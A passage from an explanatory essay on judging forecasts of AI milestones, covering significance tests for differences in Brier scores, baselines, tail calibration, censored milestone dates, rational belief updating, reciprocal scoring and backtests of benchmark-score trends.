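Under a proper score, even the true probabilities have an expected penalty, which nobody can calculate without knowing those probabilities. The score therefore can't show whether a single forecaster is right, but it can compare two forecasters of the same events, because this unavoidable penalty is the same for both.

Calibration can also help compare forecasters. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a test by Feinberg and Stewart that checks each forecaster's calibration within groups of cases where every forecaster's probability stays the same. In the rain example, the forecaster who always says 50% fails because it always rains when the second forecaster says 100%. Anyone who states the true probabilities passes with probability 1 in the long run. But *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) notes that this method picks a winner only if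 one forecaster passes and the other fails. The test also divides the record into many small groups, up to 100 for two forecasters who each use ten different probabilities.

Comparing scores requires less data. Suppose forecaster A gives 5% to each of ten milestones and forecaster B gives 20% to each:

| Milestones that happen | A's Brier score | B's Brier score | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
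| 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0400 | 5.6 in favour of A |
| 1 | 0.0925 | 0.1000 | 1.2 in favour of A |
| 2 | 0.1825 | 0.1600 | 4.0 in favour of B |
| 3 | 0.2725 | 0.2200 | 19 in favour of B |

The likelihood ratio treats the milestones as independent. A wins if one milestone happens and B wins if two do, so a single disputed outcome could reverse the ranking. If one happens, the evidence for A is still very weak, because that result is only 1.2 times as probable under A's forecasts as under B's.

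The better forecaster can easily lose by chance. Suppose the milestones are independent. If A's 5% is right, B still wins 8.6% of the time. If B's 20% is right, A wins 38% of the time, because that is the probability that at most one milestone is reached.

These errors would be much more common if A and B had answered different questions. On a shared question, both scores get worse if the milestone happens, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of the change. An event raises A's penalty by 0.90 compared with a non-event and B's by 0.60, so the difference changes by only 0.30. The variance of the difference is proportional to 0.30² = 0.09 when they answer the same questions, and to 0.90² + 0.60² = 1.17 when they answer separate sets with the same event probability. Each separate set would need 13 times as many questions for an equally precise comparison.

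A surprise can still affect the comparison when forecasters answer the same questions, because an unexpected event hurts the lower forecast more. If B correctly gives each of ten milestones a 20% chance, A gives each a lower chance, and one release settles all ten the same way, there is an 80% chance that none happens and A scores better.

### What the tests of score differences assert

Five methods can help an analyst decide whether such a difference is more than luck. Lai and colleagues describe two older tests, by Diebold and Mariano (1995) and by Giacomini and White (2006), and propose their own confidence interval. In *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, Henzi and Ziegel use e-values, the betting evidence described earlier. In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) provide intervals that an analyst can check at any time.

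To see how their claims differ, suppose A keeps saying 5% and B keeps saying 20% for 200 milestones. The true probability is 5% for the first 100 and 20% for the next 100, after a model release. If the true probability is *p*, A's expected Brier penalty minus B's is

0.2625*p* − 0.0375(1 − *p*) = 0.3*p* − 0.0375.

This is −0.0225 before the release, in A's favour, and +0.0225 after it, in B's favour. Over all 200 milestones the average is zero.

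| Method | What it tests or estimates | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Diebold–Mariano | The expected difference is zero, assuming the differences behave the same way throughout | The average is zero, but the assumption fails |
| Giacomini–White | Given what was known at the time, the expected difference was zero on every question | False |
| Lai and colleagues | The average expected difference over the questions asked | Zero |
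| Henzi and Ziegel | A was expected to do at least as well as B on every question | False after the release |
| Choe and Ramdas | A was expected to do at least as well as B on average, at every point so far | True up to the 200th question |

The Diebold–Mariano test divides the average difference in score between two forecasters by its estimated standard error, allowing for correlation between nearby questions. It assumes that the sample is large and that the mean, variance and correlations of the differences are stable. For the ten milestones, two of which occurred, the result is 0.0225/0.040 = 0.56 if correlation is ignored, far below the usual threshold of 1.96.

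This calculation can fail when milestones are rare. If none of the ten happens, every difference is −0.0375, so the estimated standard error is zero and the test statistic is infinite. This doesn't prove that A is better, because there is an 11% chance of no events even if B is right.

Giacomini and White allow the process to change, but their method restricts forecasters to a fixed window of past data and requires dependence between distant events to fade. Rejecting their hypothesis means that someone could have predicted, at least sometimes, which forecaster would do better. An analyst can look for such predictability by weighting the differences according to something already known, such as whether a surprising release had just occurred. In the example, this could reveal the change that doesn't show in the overall average. But Henzi and Ziegel cite work by Zhu and Timmermann showing that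 exact equality of this kind almost never holds in realistic settings, so a rejection is unsurprising once there is enough data.

Lai and colleagues estimate the size of the difference instead of testing whether it is zero. Let *δ*ᵢ be the amount by which the difference changes if event *i* happens, which is 0.3 for A and B. The 95% interval is

average difference ± (1.96/*n*) √Σ *δ*ᵢ²*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ).

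Nobody knows the true probabilities *p*ᵢ, but *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) can't exceed ¼. Using that limit gives a margin of ±0.093 for ten milestones, so the interval includes zero whether none, one or two of them occur. Assuming that no milestone has a probability above 10% makes the interval 40% narrower. The method uses a normal approximation, which is poor for ten rare events, and it requires milestones that settle at the same time to be independent given the past.

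Even for rain forecasts, a precise comparison requires a long record. In nearly two years of daily forecasts for Queens, New York, Lai and colleagues found that one-day forecasts had a better Brier score than two-day forecasts by 0.021 ± 0.010. The gap between four-day and five-day forecasts was 0.010 ± 0.011, so it could have been due to chance.

Henzi and Ziegel's method treats the comparison as a bet. Under the Brier score, B has the better expected score when the true probability is above 12.5%, halfway between A's 5% and B's 20%. A sceptic who doubts that A is at least as good can bet on B's 20% against 12.5%. Each event multiplies the sceptic's money by 0.20/0.125 = 1.6, and each non-event multiplies it by 0.80/0.875 = 0.914. If the sceptic starts with $1, two events in ten milestones bring it to $1.25, and reaching $20 in those ten would take seven events. If B's 20% is right, reaching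 $20 typically takes about 134 independent milestones.

The method remains valid when the process changes, but rejecting the hypothesis shows only that B was better on at least some questions, not that B was better overall. Choe and Ramdas give the example of a forecaster who is slightly better than a rival on Sundays and much worse on every other day. With enough data, this kind of test would reject the claim that the Sunday forecaster is never better, which could mislead someone choosing between the two.

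The distinction also matters for real forecasts. Henzi and Ziegel compared two versions of a model that forecasts rain in Brussels a day ahead. The fuller version, which allowed for disagreement among the underlying weather simulations, had an average Brier score of 0.117, against 0.118 for the simpler one. They tested the claim that the simpler version was always at least as good and got an e-value over 100, which is very strong evidence against it. Choe and Ramdas used the same data to test whether the fuller version was better on average, and their e-value was only 1.08.

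Choe and Ramdas also construct a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% probability that every one contains the average expected difference up to that point. For A and B, the simplest version has a margin of about ±0.144 after ten milestones when tuned for that number. This is about 50% wider than the margin from Lai and colleagues' method, but the analyst can check the result after every milestone and stop at any time. In a comparison of baseball forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds over 25,165 games, the intervals clearly favoured Las Vegas only from about the 10,000th game.

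Their main method requires a score with an upper limit, so an analyst who prefers the log score for rare milestones must cap it or use a related score they describe. Henzi and Ziegel's method works directly with the log score. Switching to the log score moves the break-even probability for A and B from 12.5% to 11%.

None of these results shows who will do better after the next release. If an analyst applied the Diebold–Mariano test to A and B just before the release in the example, the statistic would typically be about −3.4, strong evidence for A, even though B would be the better forecaster for the next 100 milestones. The average so far would also be slow to show the change, because B would need all 100 milestones to catch up. Choe and Ramdas's method also works on test sets like Dawid's, so an analyst could start a separate comparison after each major release, using a definition of "major"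 fixed in advance.

### Which baseline to beat

A forecaster can also be compared with a simple rule, called a baseline. Forecasters often report their skill relative to the baseline as a percentage. Three natural baselines for AI milestones are the base rate of similar past milestones, an extrapolated trend and a crowd forecast.

Suppose five of ten milestones are close to current benchmark scores and five are far from them. Four of the close ones and one of the far ones happen. A forecaster gave 70% to each close milestone and 20% to each far one, for a Brier score of 0.165. Whether this looks impressive depends on the baseline:

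| Baseline | Close | Far | Brier score | Forecaster's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate in earlier years | 20% | 20% | 0.340 | 51% |
| Base rate of these ten | 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 34% |
| Trend | 90% | 10% | 0.170 | 3% |
| Crowd | 75% | 20% | 0.161 | −2% |

The forecaster's penalty is 51% lower than that of the earlier base rate, but only 3% lower than the trend's and slightly higher than the crowd's. Ten milestones are too few to tell the gaps with the trend and the crowd from chance. The difference between the 51% and 3% improvements comes almost entirely from the choice of baseline.

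A base rate depends on which past milestones count as similar. If earlier organisers asked mostly about distant goals, the base rate from their questions will be low, and forecasters can easily beat it on questions about goals that models have nearly reached. Using the base rate of the ten milestones being forecast avoids this problem, but no forecaster could have known that rate beforehand.

A trend makes a more demanding baseline for benchmark scores, but the analyst has to choose how much history to use. In the earlier example, the best time horizon was 12 hours and the milestone was to reach 48 hours within six months. Suppose the horizon measured at the deadline scatters around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The trend then gives the milestone a probability of 54% if horizons double every 89 days, 25% if they double every 110 days, and 1.6% if they double every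 196 days. If the milestone is missed, a forecaster who said 20% beats the first two baselines and loses to the third, and if it is reached, these results reverse. An analyst who chooses how much history to use after seeing the outcome can therefore determine whether the forecaster beats the baseline.

A crowd forecast, such as the median on a forecasting site, may be harder to beat because its members can use the base rate, the trend and any other news. Someone who beats it consistently probably has information or judgement that the crowd lacks. But anyone who sees the crowd's figure before answering can match its score by copying it. Foster and Vohra similarly argue that a forecaster who knows any rival's method and the basis of comparison knows the test in advance, and may be able to manipulate it. Organisers can prevent copying by hiding the crowd's figure until everyone has answered.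 They should also record that figure at the same time as the individual forecasts, since a crowd that answers a month later may already have seen the next model.

Lai and colleagues point out that percentage skill is not a proper score, whatever the baseline. Suppose the baseline for a single milestone is 20% and a forecaster believes the probability is 5%. The baseline's penalty is 0.64 if the milestone happens and 0.04 if it does not, so dividing by it gives the forecaster's error 16 times as much weight when the milestone does not happen. The forecaster would get the best expected skill by stating 0.3%. Dividing the forecaster's total penalty by the baseline's total over many questions reduces this distortion, but it can still be large for a short list of rare milestones. Winkler's skill score, which Lai and colleagues also describe, avoids the problem by dividing each difference in penalty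 by a weight that depends only on the two forecasts.

Subtracting the baseline's score instead of dividing by it also keeps the score proper. If A and B answer the same questions, the baseline cancels out of the comparison, so it cannot change which of them has the better score. It can still show whether either improves on a simple rule.

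## Evidence from partial results, dates and revised forecasts

A milestone question resolves to a single yes or no, but forecasters usually also have expectations about what scores systems will reach and when the milestone will occur, and they revise their views as news arrives. An analyst can check some of this before any system reaches the milestone.

### Forecasting the score itself

Suppose the milestone is a score of at least 60% on a benchmark by December. Two forecasters each state a normal distribution (a bell curve) for the best score on that date, and the best score turns out to be 44%:

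| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30% | 40% |
| Standard deviation | 8 points | 10 points |
| Probability of 60% or more | 0.01% | 2.3% |
| Brier score on the milestone | 0.0000 | 0.0005 |
| Probability of 44% or less | 96% | 66% |
| CRPS (explained below) | 9.7 | 3.0 |

A does slightly better on the yes/no question because A was more confident that no system would reach 60%. But the score of 44% surprised A and was close to what B expected.

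The probability integral transform, or PIT, is the probability that a forecaster gave to a result at or below the actual one. If *F*(*x*) is the stated probability of a result of at most *x*, and *y* is the actual result, the PIT is *F*(*y*). It is 0.96 for A and 0.66 for B. Over many forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's PIT values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Arnold and colleagues describe how to read a histogram of these values. A lean to one side means the forecasts are biased, a U shape means they are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means they are too wide.

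Some forecasters give only a few quantiles, such as the scores they think the best model has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of staying below. If the result falls between the 50% and 90% quantiles, the PIT must be between 0.5 and 0.9. Arnold and colleagues use these bounds to test quantile forecasts without guessing the rest of the distribution.

A histogram can be flat even when the individual forecasts are poor. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) discusses a forecaster who knows the right distribution but tosses a coin each time to decide whether to shift a copy of it up or down, then forecasts an equal mix of the original and the copy. Each forecast is biased, but the upward and downward biases cancel across forecasts, so the histogram is perfectly flat.

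The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, measures the error of a whole distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*,

where 1{*y* ≤ *x*} is 1 if the result is at most *x* and 0 otherwise. For each threshold *x*, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "Will the result be at most *x*?", so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. With benchmark scores in percentage points, it is close to the sum over 100 questions, one for each whole percentage. It is a proper score, and for someone who names a single number with certainty it equals the distance between that number and the result.

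All these thresholds together provide only one observation. A gave a 31% chance to a score of at least 34%, 16% to at least 38% and 7% to at least 42%, and all three happened. Any system that scores 42% has also passed 34% and 38%, so A gave the combined result a 7% chance, not the roughly 1 in 300 that multiplying the probabilities would suggest. Adding thresholds shows more precisely how far off A was, but finding out whether A is usually that far off requires results from other releases.

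### Giving high scores more weight

Someone worried about very capable systems may care little about the difference between 30% and 40%. A threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the squared term at each threshold *x* by a weight *w*(*x*), which might be 1 above some cutoff and 0 below it. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) notes that this score remains proper for distributions with a finite mean. The weight depends on the threshold, not on the outcome, so the score avoids the forecaster's dilemma.

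In the example, if only thresholds above 60% count, A's score is almost zero and B's is 0.001. The lower forecast scores better, as it did on the yes/no question, because no system came near those thresholds. If the weight starts at 40%, B leads by 1.8 to 3.5. Moving the weight towards the milestone makes the score more relevant but discards the partial results that made it informative. The analyst therefore has to choose a compromise before seeing the scores.

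### Does a good fit in the middle support the tail?

Suppose a third forecaster agrees with B but sees a 1% chance of a breakthrough that would put the best score around 80% instead of 40%, with the same standard deviation. B puts the chance of a score of 80% or more at about 1 in 32,000. The third forecaster puts it at about 1 in 200, which is 160 times as high.

The CRPS hardly distinguishes B from the third forecaster. If B is right, B's expected score is 5.64. Whichever of the two is right, the other's expected score is only 0.003 higher, a gap nobody could detect in a realistic number of releases.

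Brehmer and Strokorb prove that every proper score has this weakness. They mix the true distribution with a small share *λ* of one with a heavier tail, meaning that the more extreme a result is, the larger its probability relative to the true one. The mixture has the wrong tail however small *λ* is. But its expected score exceeds that of the true distribution by at most *λ*/(1 − *λ*) times a fixed number, so a small enough *λ* makes the difference as close to zero as one likes. Allen and colleagues show that using several proper scores together does not help.

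The theorem concerns the shape of the tail as results become ever more extreme, so it does not rule out scoring forecasts of a fixed milestone. With enough cases, yes/no outcomes for reaching 80% can distinguish a probability of 1 in 200 from one of 1 in 32,000.

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail directly. For a high threshold *t*, they ask two questions:

- **Occurrence:** do results exceed *t* as often as forecast? The number of results above *t*, divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities, should be close to 1.
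- **Severity:** when a result does exceed *t*, is the excess about as large as forecast? The analyst calculates the PIT within the tail, (*F*(*y*) − *F*(*t*))/(1 − *F*(*t*)), which should again spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the best score had been 58%, for example, B's PIT within the tail above 50% would have been 0.77.

One study compared two statistical corrections of the same weather simulations, using 81,548 one-day rain forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. The correction based on a logistic distribution had a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) about 1% better. But its tails were much too light, so it badly understated the probability of heavy rain and was the worse choice for flood warnings despite its better score. The other correction used a distribution from extreme value theory and was far more reliable in the tail, although it too failed some of the tests.

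Overall calibration does not imply calibration in the tail, or vice versa. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) therefore adds a penalty for errors in the tail to the score that a weather model minimises in training.

Allen and colleagues still had about 400 results at a threshold of 15 millimetres, roughly the wettest 0.5% of cases. By contrast, someone who forecasts 50 benchmark scores and gives each a 1% chance of passing a high threshold should expect an average of only 0.5 scores to pass it. With so few events, a good fit in the middle of the distribution supports the forecast for the tail only if there is reason to think that the same process produces both. This is plausible for a score slightly above the trend, since earlier scores have also scattered around it. It is much less plausible for a score doubled by a new training method, because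 nobody could have estimated the chance of that from earlier releases.

### Milestones that have not arrived yet

Many forecasters give a distribution over dates instead of a probability for one deadline. If the milestone has not yet arrived, its date is "censored", meaning that forecasters know only that it is later than today. The term comes from medical statistics, where it describes patients who are still alive when a study ends.

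Such forecasts can still have a log score. If the milestone has arrived, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the period in which it arrived. If it has not, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to all later dates. Suppose C and D gave the milestone 20% and 60% by the end of the second year:

| | C's probability | D's probability | C's log score | D's log score |
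|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives in year 1 | 5% | 20% | 3.00 | 1.61 |
| Arrives in year 2 | 15% | 40% | 1.90 | 0.92 |
| Has not arrived | 80% | 40% | 0.22 | 0.92 |

If nothing has happened after two years, C's log penalty is 0.22 and D's is 0.92. That result favours C, but only modestly, because it was just twice as probable under C's forecast as under D's. In LEAP, the expert survey described earlier, multiplying the median answers gives about a 20% chance that the panel will agree before 2039 that AGI exists. If the panel hasn't agreed by then, the log penalty for that forecast will also be 0.22.

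This scoring is proper if the organiser fixes the cutoff in advance, because the forecaster is then answering an ordinary question with three possible answers: year 1, year 2 and later. But it rewards honesty only about the periods before the cutoff, so C would have the same score whether the remaining 80% was on the third year or on the next century.

A cutoff that the organiser did not fix in advance is also acceptable if it carries no information about when the milestone will arrive. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving in the second year, and if it is slow, it will not arrive at all. The forecaster's actual probability is therefore 25%. But suppose the organiser drops the question after one year if progress looks slow. A dropped question doesn't affect anyone's score, and the milestone arrives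 half the time on the questions that continue, so the forecaster would get the best expected score by stating 50%.

Leaving out the milestones that have not arrived is also a mistake. Suppose many milestones each have a median waiting time of four years, with a constant chance of arriving at any moment. After two years, about 29% will have arrived. If only those are counted, a forecaster who correctly stated a median of four years would seem to have predicted every milestone at least two years too late.

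### From dates to releases

AI milestones tend to arrive with new models, so a forecaster can state a probability for each release instead of each year. If four releases are due before a deadline and each has a 5% chance of reaching the milestone, given that the earlier ones did not, the overall probability is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%.

Adding the four probabilities gives 20%, which is nearly right here, but at 30% per release it would give 120% instead of the correct 76%. A forecaster who gives the milestone a 20% chance of being reached by the deadline and expects four equally promising releases should give each release a probability of 1 − 0.8^(1/4), or 5.4%.

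If each of four releases has a 5% chance of reaching the milestone and a company postpones two of them until after the deadline, the overall probability falls from 18.5% to 9.75%. Log penalties add up, so four 5% forecasts that do not come true receive the same total penalty, 0.205, as a single 18.5% forecast that does not come true.

Two forecasters can agree on the total probability of reaching a milestone within four releases but disagree about the timing. One might give each release a 5% chance. The other, who thinks later models are more promising, might give the four releases 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%. The totals are almost the same, at 18.5% and 18.6%, but the probability of reaching the milestone within the first two releases is 9.75% for the first forecaster and 5.9% for the second.

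The figure of 5% may also be an average over two possibilities. If the chance is either 1% at every release or 9% at every release, and both are equally plausible, the first release has a 5% chance. The chance of at least one success in four releases is then 17.7%, compared with 18.5% if each release had an independent 5% chance, because a failure at one release makes failures at the others more likely. After three failures the forecaster should lower the probability for the fourth release to 4.5%, since the 1% case has become more plausible.

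### Revised probabilities

Forecasters revise their probabilities long before a question settles, and these revisions are also evidence. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) compares the movement in a forecaster's probability with the reduction in their uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. For a probability *p*, uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), the same formula as in the Brier decomposition but applied to a single forecast. If a forecaster updates correctly, their expected movement equals the expected reduction in their uncertainty.

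The proof needs only the fact that a rational forecaster cannot expect to move in a particular direction. Someone who expects to say 20% tomorrow should say 20% today. If the probability changes from *p* to *p*′, a little algebra shows that

movement − reduction in uncertainty = (1 − 2*p*)(*p*′ − *p*).

The expected value of *p*′ is *p*, so the right-hand side averages zero, whatever kind of news arrives. The excess therefore also averages zero over a whole series of revisions.

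For example, the forecaster with four releases ahead, each with a 5% chance of success, starts at 18.5%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.151. If every release fails, which happens 81% of the time, the forecast falls to 14.3%, 9.75%, 5% and finally 0%, for a total movement of only 0.009. If a release succeeds, the forecast jumps to 100%, and the total movement is between 0.66 and 0.91, depending on the release. The average over all cases is 0.151, as the identity requires. A collection of rare milestones that nobody has reached will therefore usually show too little movement, even if every forecaster updated perfectly.

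Now suppose someone states 5%, 20%, 10%, 30% and 15% in turn for the same milestone.

- movement = 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.20² + 0.15² = 0.095
- reduction in uncertainty = 0.05 × 0.95 − 0.15 × 0.85 = −0.080
- excess = 0.095 − (−0.080) = 0.175

The forecaster revised the forecast a good deal and ended up less certain than at the start, but one such series proves little. For a rational forecaster, the movement so far plus the remaining uncertainty should on average equal the initial uncertainty of 0.0475. Here the sum is 0.2225, about 4.7 times as large. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that can't be negative reaches 4.7 times its expected value at most 21% of the time, so this bound does not rule out that the forecaster was rational and received an unusual run of news.

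Vovk (2023), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, proves that no series of revisions is strictly inconsistent as long as the forecasts never give a possible event zero probability, because outside information could have justified every revision. A sceptic can show only that the series was improbable, and Vovk has the sceptic do this by trading on the revisions. The excess of 0.175 is the profit from such trading. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the milestone happens, and its price always equals the current forecast, *p*. A sceptic who always holds 1 − 2*p* contracts has 0.9 of one at 5%, 0.6 at 20%, 0.8 at 10% and 0.4 at 30%. The four revisions bring a gain of 13.5 cents, a loss of 6, a gain of 16 and a loss of 6. The total profit is 17.5 cents, and the sceptic can collect it before the question settles.

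This strategy always buys when the probability is below 50%, so it profits if the probability then rises. Someone who moved steadily from 5% to 20%, 35% and 50% would have an excess of 0.27, more than the forecaster who went back and forth. For rare milestones, a large excess may therefore mean only that the early forecasts were too low. If one surprising release made a forecaster raise twenty probabilities at once, the excess would appear in all twenty questions but reflect a single event.

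Stronger conclusions require many independent series. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that 200 settled series starting at 50% should have a total movement of about 50, and that with correct updating the total will fall between 14.6 and 85.4 at least 95% of the time. They prefer a more powerful test based on a normal approximation, but recommend it only when total movement is at least 3. The four revisions above have a total movement of 0.095, which is too little for that test.

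They applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, these people's forecasts moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified, and those who revised too much on one event tended to do so on others. Apart from very rapid fluctuations, prices on the betting exchange Betfair showed almost no excess movement.

A forecast can move too much because the forecaster overreacts to news or neglects what they knew before, and too little because of the opposite faults. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Someone with this habit who forecasts AI milestones would revise too much on rumours and minor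 benchmark results, and too little when a much stronger model came out. These errors could cancel out in the total movement, so revisions after major releases are worth testing separately.

### Why shifting median dates are harder to judge

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asks its users when the first general AI system will appear and publishes the median of their dates. That median has shifted by years since the question opened. Augenblick and Rabin's identity applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to a median date, so it cannot be used to infer from large shifts that the users do not know what they are doing.

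Dates have no fixed scale like the 0 to 1 range of probabilities, so an analyst needs the forecaster's variance to judge whether a forecast date has moved too much. Augenblick and Rabin show that the expected squared movement in an average equals the expected reduction in variance. Suppose a forecaster's average date for a milestone moves from 2040 to 2032 and then to 2035. The squared movements add up to 8² + 3² = 73. That total would be unremarkable if the forecaster's initial standard deviation was 15 years (a variance of 225), but surprising if it was 5 years (a variance of 25).

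That rule does not hold for medians, because a rational forecaster can expect their median to move. Suppose someone thinks a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2040, and will learn next year which date is right. Their median today is 2030. Next year it will be 2030 with probability 60% and 2040 with probability 40%, so they should expect it to move four years later on average.

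A median forecast date can also move later because time passes. If a forecaster gives each release a 5% chance of reaching the milestone and expects four releases a year, the median is always about 14 releases, or three and a half years, away. Each year without success moves the median date one year later, even though the forecaster has not changed their mind. On a site like Metaculus, the median also moves when different people take part.

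An analyst can fix this by recording the probability of a fixed event, such as the system appearing by the end of 2032, each time someone revises their distribution. The analyst can then apply the identity to that person's probabilities. The result is less clear for a crowd, because the median of many people's probabilities may not behave like one person's belief, even if everyone is rational.

### Checks between related questions

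Some errors are visible on the day of the forecast. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 12% chance by the end of 2027 and a 9% chance by the end of 2028. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because anything that happens by 2027 has also happened by 2028. A sceptic could sell the 2027 contract for 12 cents, buy the 2028 contract for 9 cents and keep the 3 cents without any risk of loss, since whenever the first contract pays out, so does the second. Vovk uses the traditional name "Dutch book" for such a set of bets.

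Correcting the inconsistency also improves the forecasts. If the forecaster replaces both figures with their average, 10.5%, the total Brier score falls in every possible case:

| Outcome | 12% and 9% | 10.5% and 10.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Not by 2028 | 0.0225 | 0.0221 |
| Only by 2028 | 0.8425 | 0.8121 |
| By 2027 | 1.6025 | 1.6021 |

Related forecasts must also be consistent with each other. A score of at least 60% can't be more probable than a score of at least 50% on the same benchmark version. The probabilities that different companies will be the first to reach a milestone can't add up to more than 100%. Conditional forecasts must match the unconditional ones. If someone gives a 50% chance that a company releases its next model this year, a 30% chance of the milestone if it does, and a 5% chance if it doesn't, the overall probability must be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%. If they state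 10% instead, at least one of the four figures is wrong, but this check can't identify which.

These checks can find errors but cannot show that a forecaster is right. Someone who gives every milestone a 0.1% chance of happening by 2027 and a 0.2% chance by 2028 passes the test of dates, even if half of the milestones are about to happen.

### Predicting other forecasters

Some questions won't be settled soon enough to be useful, and others, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented, will never be settled. For these, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes rewarding people for predicting other forecasters' answers. The organiser recruits people with strong records, divides them into two groups that don't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their answer is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to work hard and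 answer honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

In an example from the paper, three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers agree. They could all say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The first two outcomes are ruled out if everyone knows that at least one person always works hard and everyone believes that hard work leads to the same answer.

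Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions with known answers, such as temperatures, oil prices and Covid-19 cases 26 days later. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three conditions:

| Condition | People | Median error (standardised, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Told that accuracy would not count | 433 | −0.34 |
| Rewarded for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |

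Rewarding people for matching a panel of superforecasters worked about as well as rewarding them for accuracy. On a second measure, which used five percentiles from each person, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse (−0.51 against −0.61). But that measure sums the squared distances between each percentile and the outcome, so a forecaster would minimise it by giving the same number for all five. It is therefore weak evidence of whether the method produces good distributions, which would matter most for rare events.

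*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends supplementing ordinary accuracy scores with reciprocal scoring for long-range questions about threats to humanity. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because its questions were settled within a month and the panel that people had to match had a proven record on such questions. No panel has such a record for AGI, and if both groups share a mistaken view, the method rewards everyone for repeating it.

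Scoring forecasts by their squared distance from another group's median can also suppress private information. Suppose an employee of an AI company has seen an unreleased model and believes that a milestone has a 30% chance, but expects the other group's median to be 5%. The employee would then expect no penalty for stating 5% and a penalty of (0.30 − 0.05)² = 0.0625 for stating 30%. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty would instead be 0.0625 higher for stating 5% than for stating 30%.

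Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of discovering the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help with an obscure article that anyone might find, but not with a confidential test result that outsiders cannot see. An organiser could instead ask everyone for their own probability and their prediction of the other group's median. The employee's 30% would then be on record and could be scored in the ordinary way if the question ever settles.

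## Backtests and recalibration

When a weather service upgrades its forecasting model, its past record describes the old model. Meteorologists run the new model on past dates instead of waiting years for a new record. For each date, they give it only the measurements available that day and compare its forecast with the weather that followed. They call these runs reforecasts. In 2006, Hamill, Whitaker and Mullen recommended them as a way to get a long record from a single, unchanged system.

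Suppose the new version of a weather model gives a 20% chance of rain on 400 past days, and it rained on 30% of them. The forecasting service can treat the model's 20% as 30% from the first day of use, with a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. Using the previous version's record instead would correct for the wrong model's errors.

Reforecasts account for changes in the forecaster, but not for changes in the world. If the climate became drier and it rained on only 20% of such days, the correction would make accurate forecasts wrong. This risk is greater for AI than for weather. Rerunning a forecasting method on 2023 and 2024 shows how it would have performed in those years, but that may be a poor guide to how it would perform in a year when AI systems do much of the research.

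Some forecasters are also easier to rerun than others. An analyst can rerun a formula exactly, but a person can't forecast 2024 again because they remember what happened. Language models fall in between because an analyst can restrict the information they receive but can't easily remove what they learned in training.

### Backtesting a trend

Outside meteorology, people usually call such a rerun a backtest. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues backtested six formulas for predicting benchmark scores, using 38 language models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each formula to the first group and tested it on the second without changing it. They then did the same, fitting to the first two groups and testing on the third, and fitting to the first three and testing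 on the fourth.

The simplest formula predicts the score directly from the release date *x*:

score = 1/(1 + e^−(*ax* + *b*)).

This S-shaped curve keeps the score between 0 and 1. Other formulas use training compute instead of the date, or work in two steps, first predicting a model's general ability with a straight line and then converting ability into a score with an S-shaped curve. One measure of ability is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. The other, PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models.

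The typical errors (root mean square) for frontier models, in percentage points, were:

| Route to the score | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Pimpale and colleagues chose the formula that goes from date through Elo for their own forecasts, because almost every frontier model has a public Elo rating. Its error of 9.5 points probably slightly understates its error on new models, since it was one of the best of six formulas tried on a few frontier models, and some of that success would be luck. An unbiased estimate would require testing it on other models that weren't used to choose it.

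The backtest also covered short periods, some of only two months, while the forecasts looked about a year ahead. Tests this short can't easily show whether the errors came from a wrong slope, which would make them grow with time, or from individual models scattering around a correct trend, which would leave them about as large after a year as after two months.

The forecasts covered SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software), Cybench (computer security) and RE-Bench (research engineering for AI). Pimpale and colleagues made one set for models running in simple software and another for models running in the best software anyone had built for the test:

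| Benchmark | January 2026, simple software | January 2026, best software | Date of a high score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
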